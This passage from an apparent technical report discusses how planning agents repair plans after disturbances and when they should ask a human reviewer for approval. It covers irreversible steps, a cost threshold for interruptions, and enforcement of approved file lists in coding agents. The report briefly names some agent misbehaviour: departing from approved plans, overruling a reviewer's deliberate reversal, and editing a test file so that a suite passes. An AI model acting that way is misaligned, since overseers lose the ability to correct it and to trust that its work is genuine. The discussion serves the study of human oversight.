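While the robot is in room 2, somebody moves B1 away from B2. Kernels 3 to 7 are now false, and kernels 1 and 2 require the robot to be in room 1. PLANEX would call STRIPS, which could send the robot back to room 1. Kernel 1 would then hold, and PLANEX would restart the plan from the first step.

None of the refinement guarantees determines whether the robot may repeat the push. Ordered monotonicity limits only what the planner's own operators change, and the DRP doesn't account for other people. The outline includes pushing B1 to B2, so repeating the push is reasonable if B1 rolled away by accident, but it would overrule the reviewer if they moved B1 on purpose. The same question arises when a colleague reverts an agent's change during a run and the agent notices only that a test has started failing again. In both cases, the agent should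 ask if it can't tell whether the change was deliberate.

### Steps that can't be undone

None of the three repair methods can undo an action the agent has already performed. Fikes's robot moves boxes with a push bar, so if it can't pull, a box it has pushed into a corner stays there. A new plan and a new request for approval both have to start from that situation. The plan the reviewer would have chosen at the outset may no longer be possible, and the reviewer needs to know which earlier steps ruled out the alternatives.

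The best time to ask the reviewer is therefore before an irreversible step. The agent can first check whether the rest of the approved plan still has a refinement, as in the planned parts of de Silva and colleagues' programs. If it doesn't, all the options are still open to the reviewer. SHOPFixer makes this check easier because it records which later steps depend on which facts, so it can detect that a step will fail before the agent reaches it. This only works for facts the agent can observe in advance. Fikes's robot could not have used such a record to predict that D1 was closed, because it had to go there to find out.

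A step that is reversible in the model can have irreversible consequences outside it. Pushing B1 back to its old position restores the facts about B1, but it doesn't undo any injury to someone who tripped over the box in the meantime.

### How often to interrupt the reviewer

Researchers who study agents with intentions similarly ask how often an agent should stop acting to reconsider its plan. A cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity, while a bold one first finishes its current plan. Kinny and Georgeff compared the two in Tileworld, a simulated environment that changes while the agent acts. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time thinking. When it changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they abandoned hopeless plans sooner. Later work defines an ideal agent as one that reconsiders exactly when doing so will change its mind.

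For approval, the equivalent ideal is to ask exactly when the reviewer would reject the change. An agent can't know this in advance, but it can compare the expected costs. Let q be the probability that the reviewer would object to the change, r the probability that they would spot the problem if asked, h the harm they would prevent and c the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile if

q × r × h > c.

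If an interruption takes two minutes, a bad change takes three hours to repair, and the reviewer always spots the problem, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an objection is above about 1.1 percent. If the harm would take 60 hours to repair, the threshold falls to about 0.06 percent. The agent should ask before irreversible steps even when an objection is unlikely.

The value of r probably depends on how often the agent asks. If a reviewer who sees 50 requests an hour stops reading them and spots one bad change in ten, the first threshold rises to about 11 percent. Asking more often can then let more bad changes through.

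The Satellite results suggest that the rule for asking strongly affects how often an agent interrupts the reviewer. Rewrite requires the agent's complete history to remain a valid decomposition. An agent that asked whenever this requirement failed would interrupt the reviewer in 15 to 40 percent of the disturbed runs, sometimes only to recalibrate an instrument. Under SHOPFixer's rule, it would never ask, and the reviewer would learn about repeated attempts only afterwards. A better rule would let the agent restart a failed task without asking if the abandoned attempt left the abstract facts unchanged.

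### Approval in current coding agents

The coding agents described at the start of the report, such as Claude Code in auto mode, ask for approval of the plan before the first edit, but the five cases arise later. If an agent asks only once, either that approval must also cover later repairs or the agent must recognise when it has gone beyond the plan and stop.

Asking for approval before every action would catch more changes, but a reviewer who sees only "run this command" may not be able to tell a harmless retry from a new plan. In each request, the agent would need to identify the approved step the command belongs to, or state that it belongs to none.

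Some research systems, such as PilotRL, revise the plan while carrying it out. In a product, the agent would have to keep the approved version and compare each revision with it.

Agents often depart even from plans they wrote themselves, so their own judgement is a weak basis for deciding when to stop. Software outside the agent can enforce some limits, such as the list of permitted files in an OSFoundry plan. In the discount fault example, a program could pause the run when the agent tried to edit a test file, and the reviewer could decide whether to change the plan. The program doesn't need to define what counts as a refinement of "make the test suite pass", but it can't detect a bad repair inside the permitted files.
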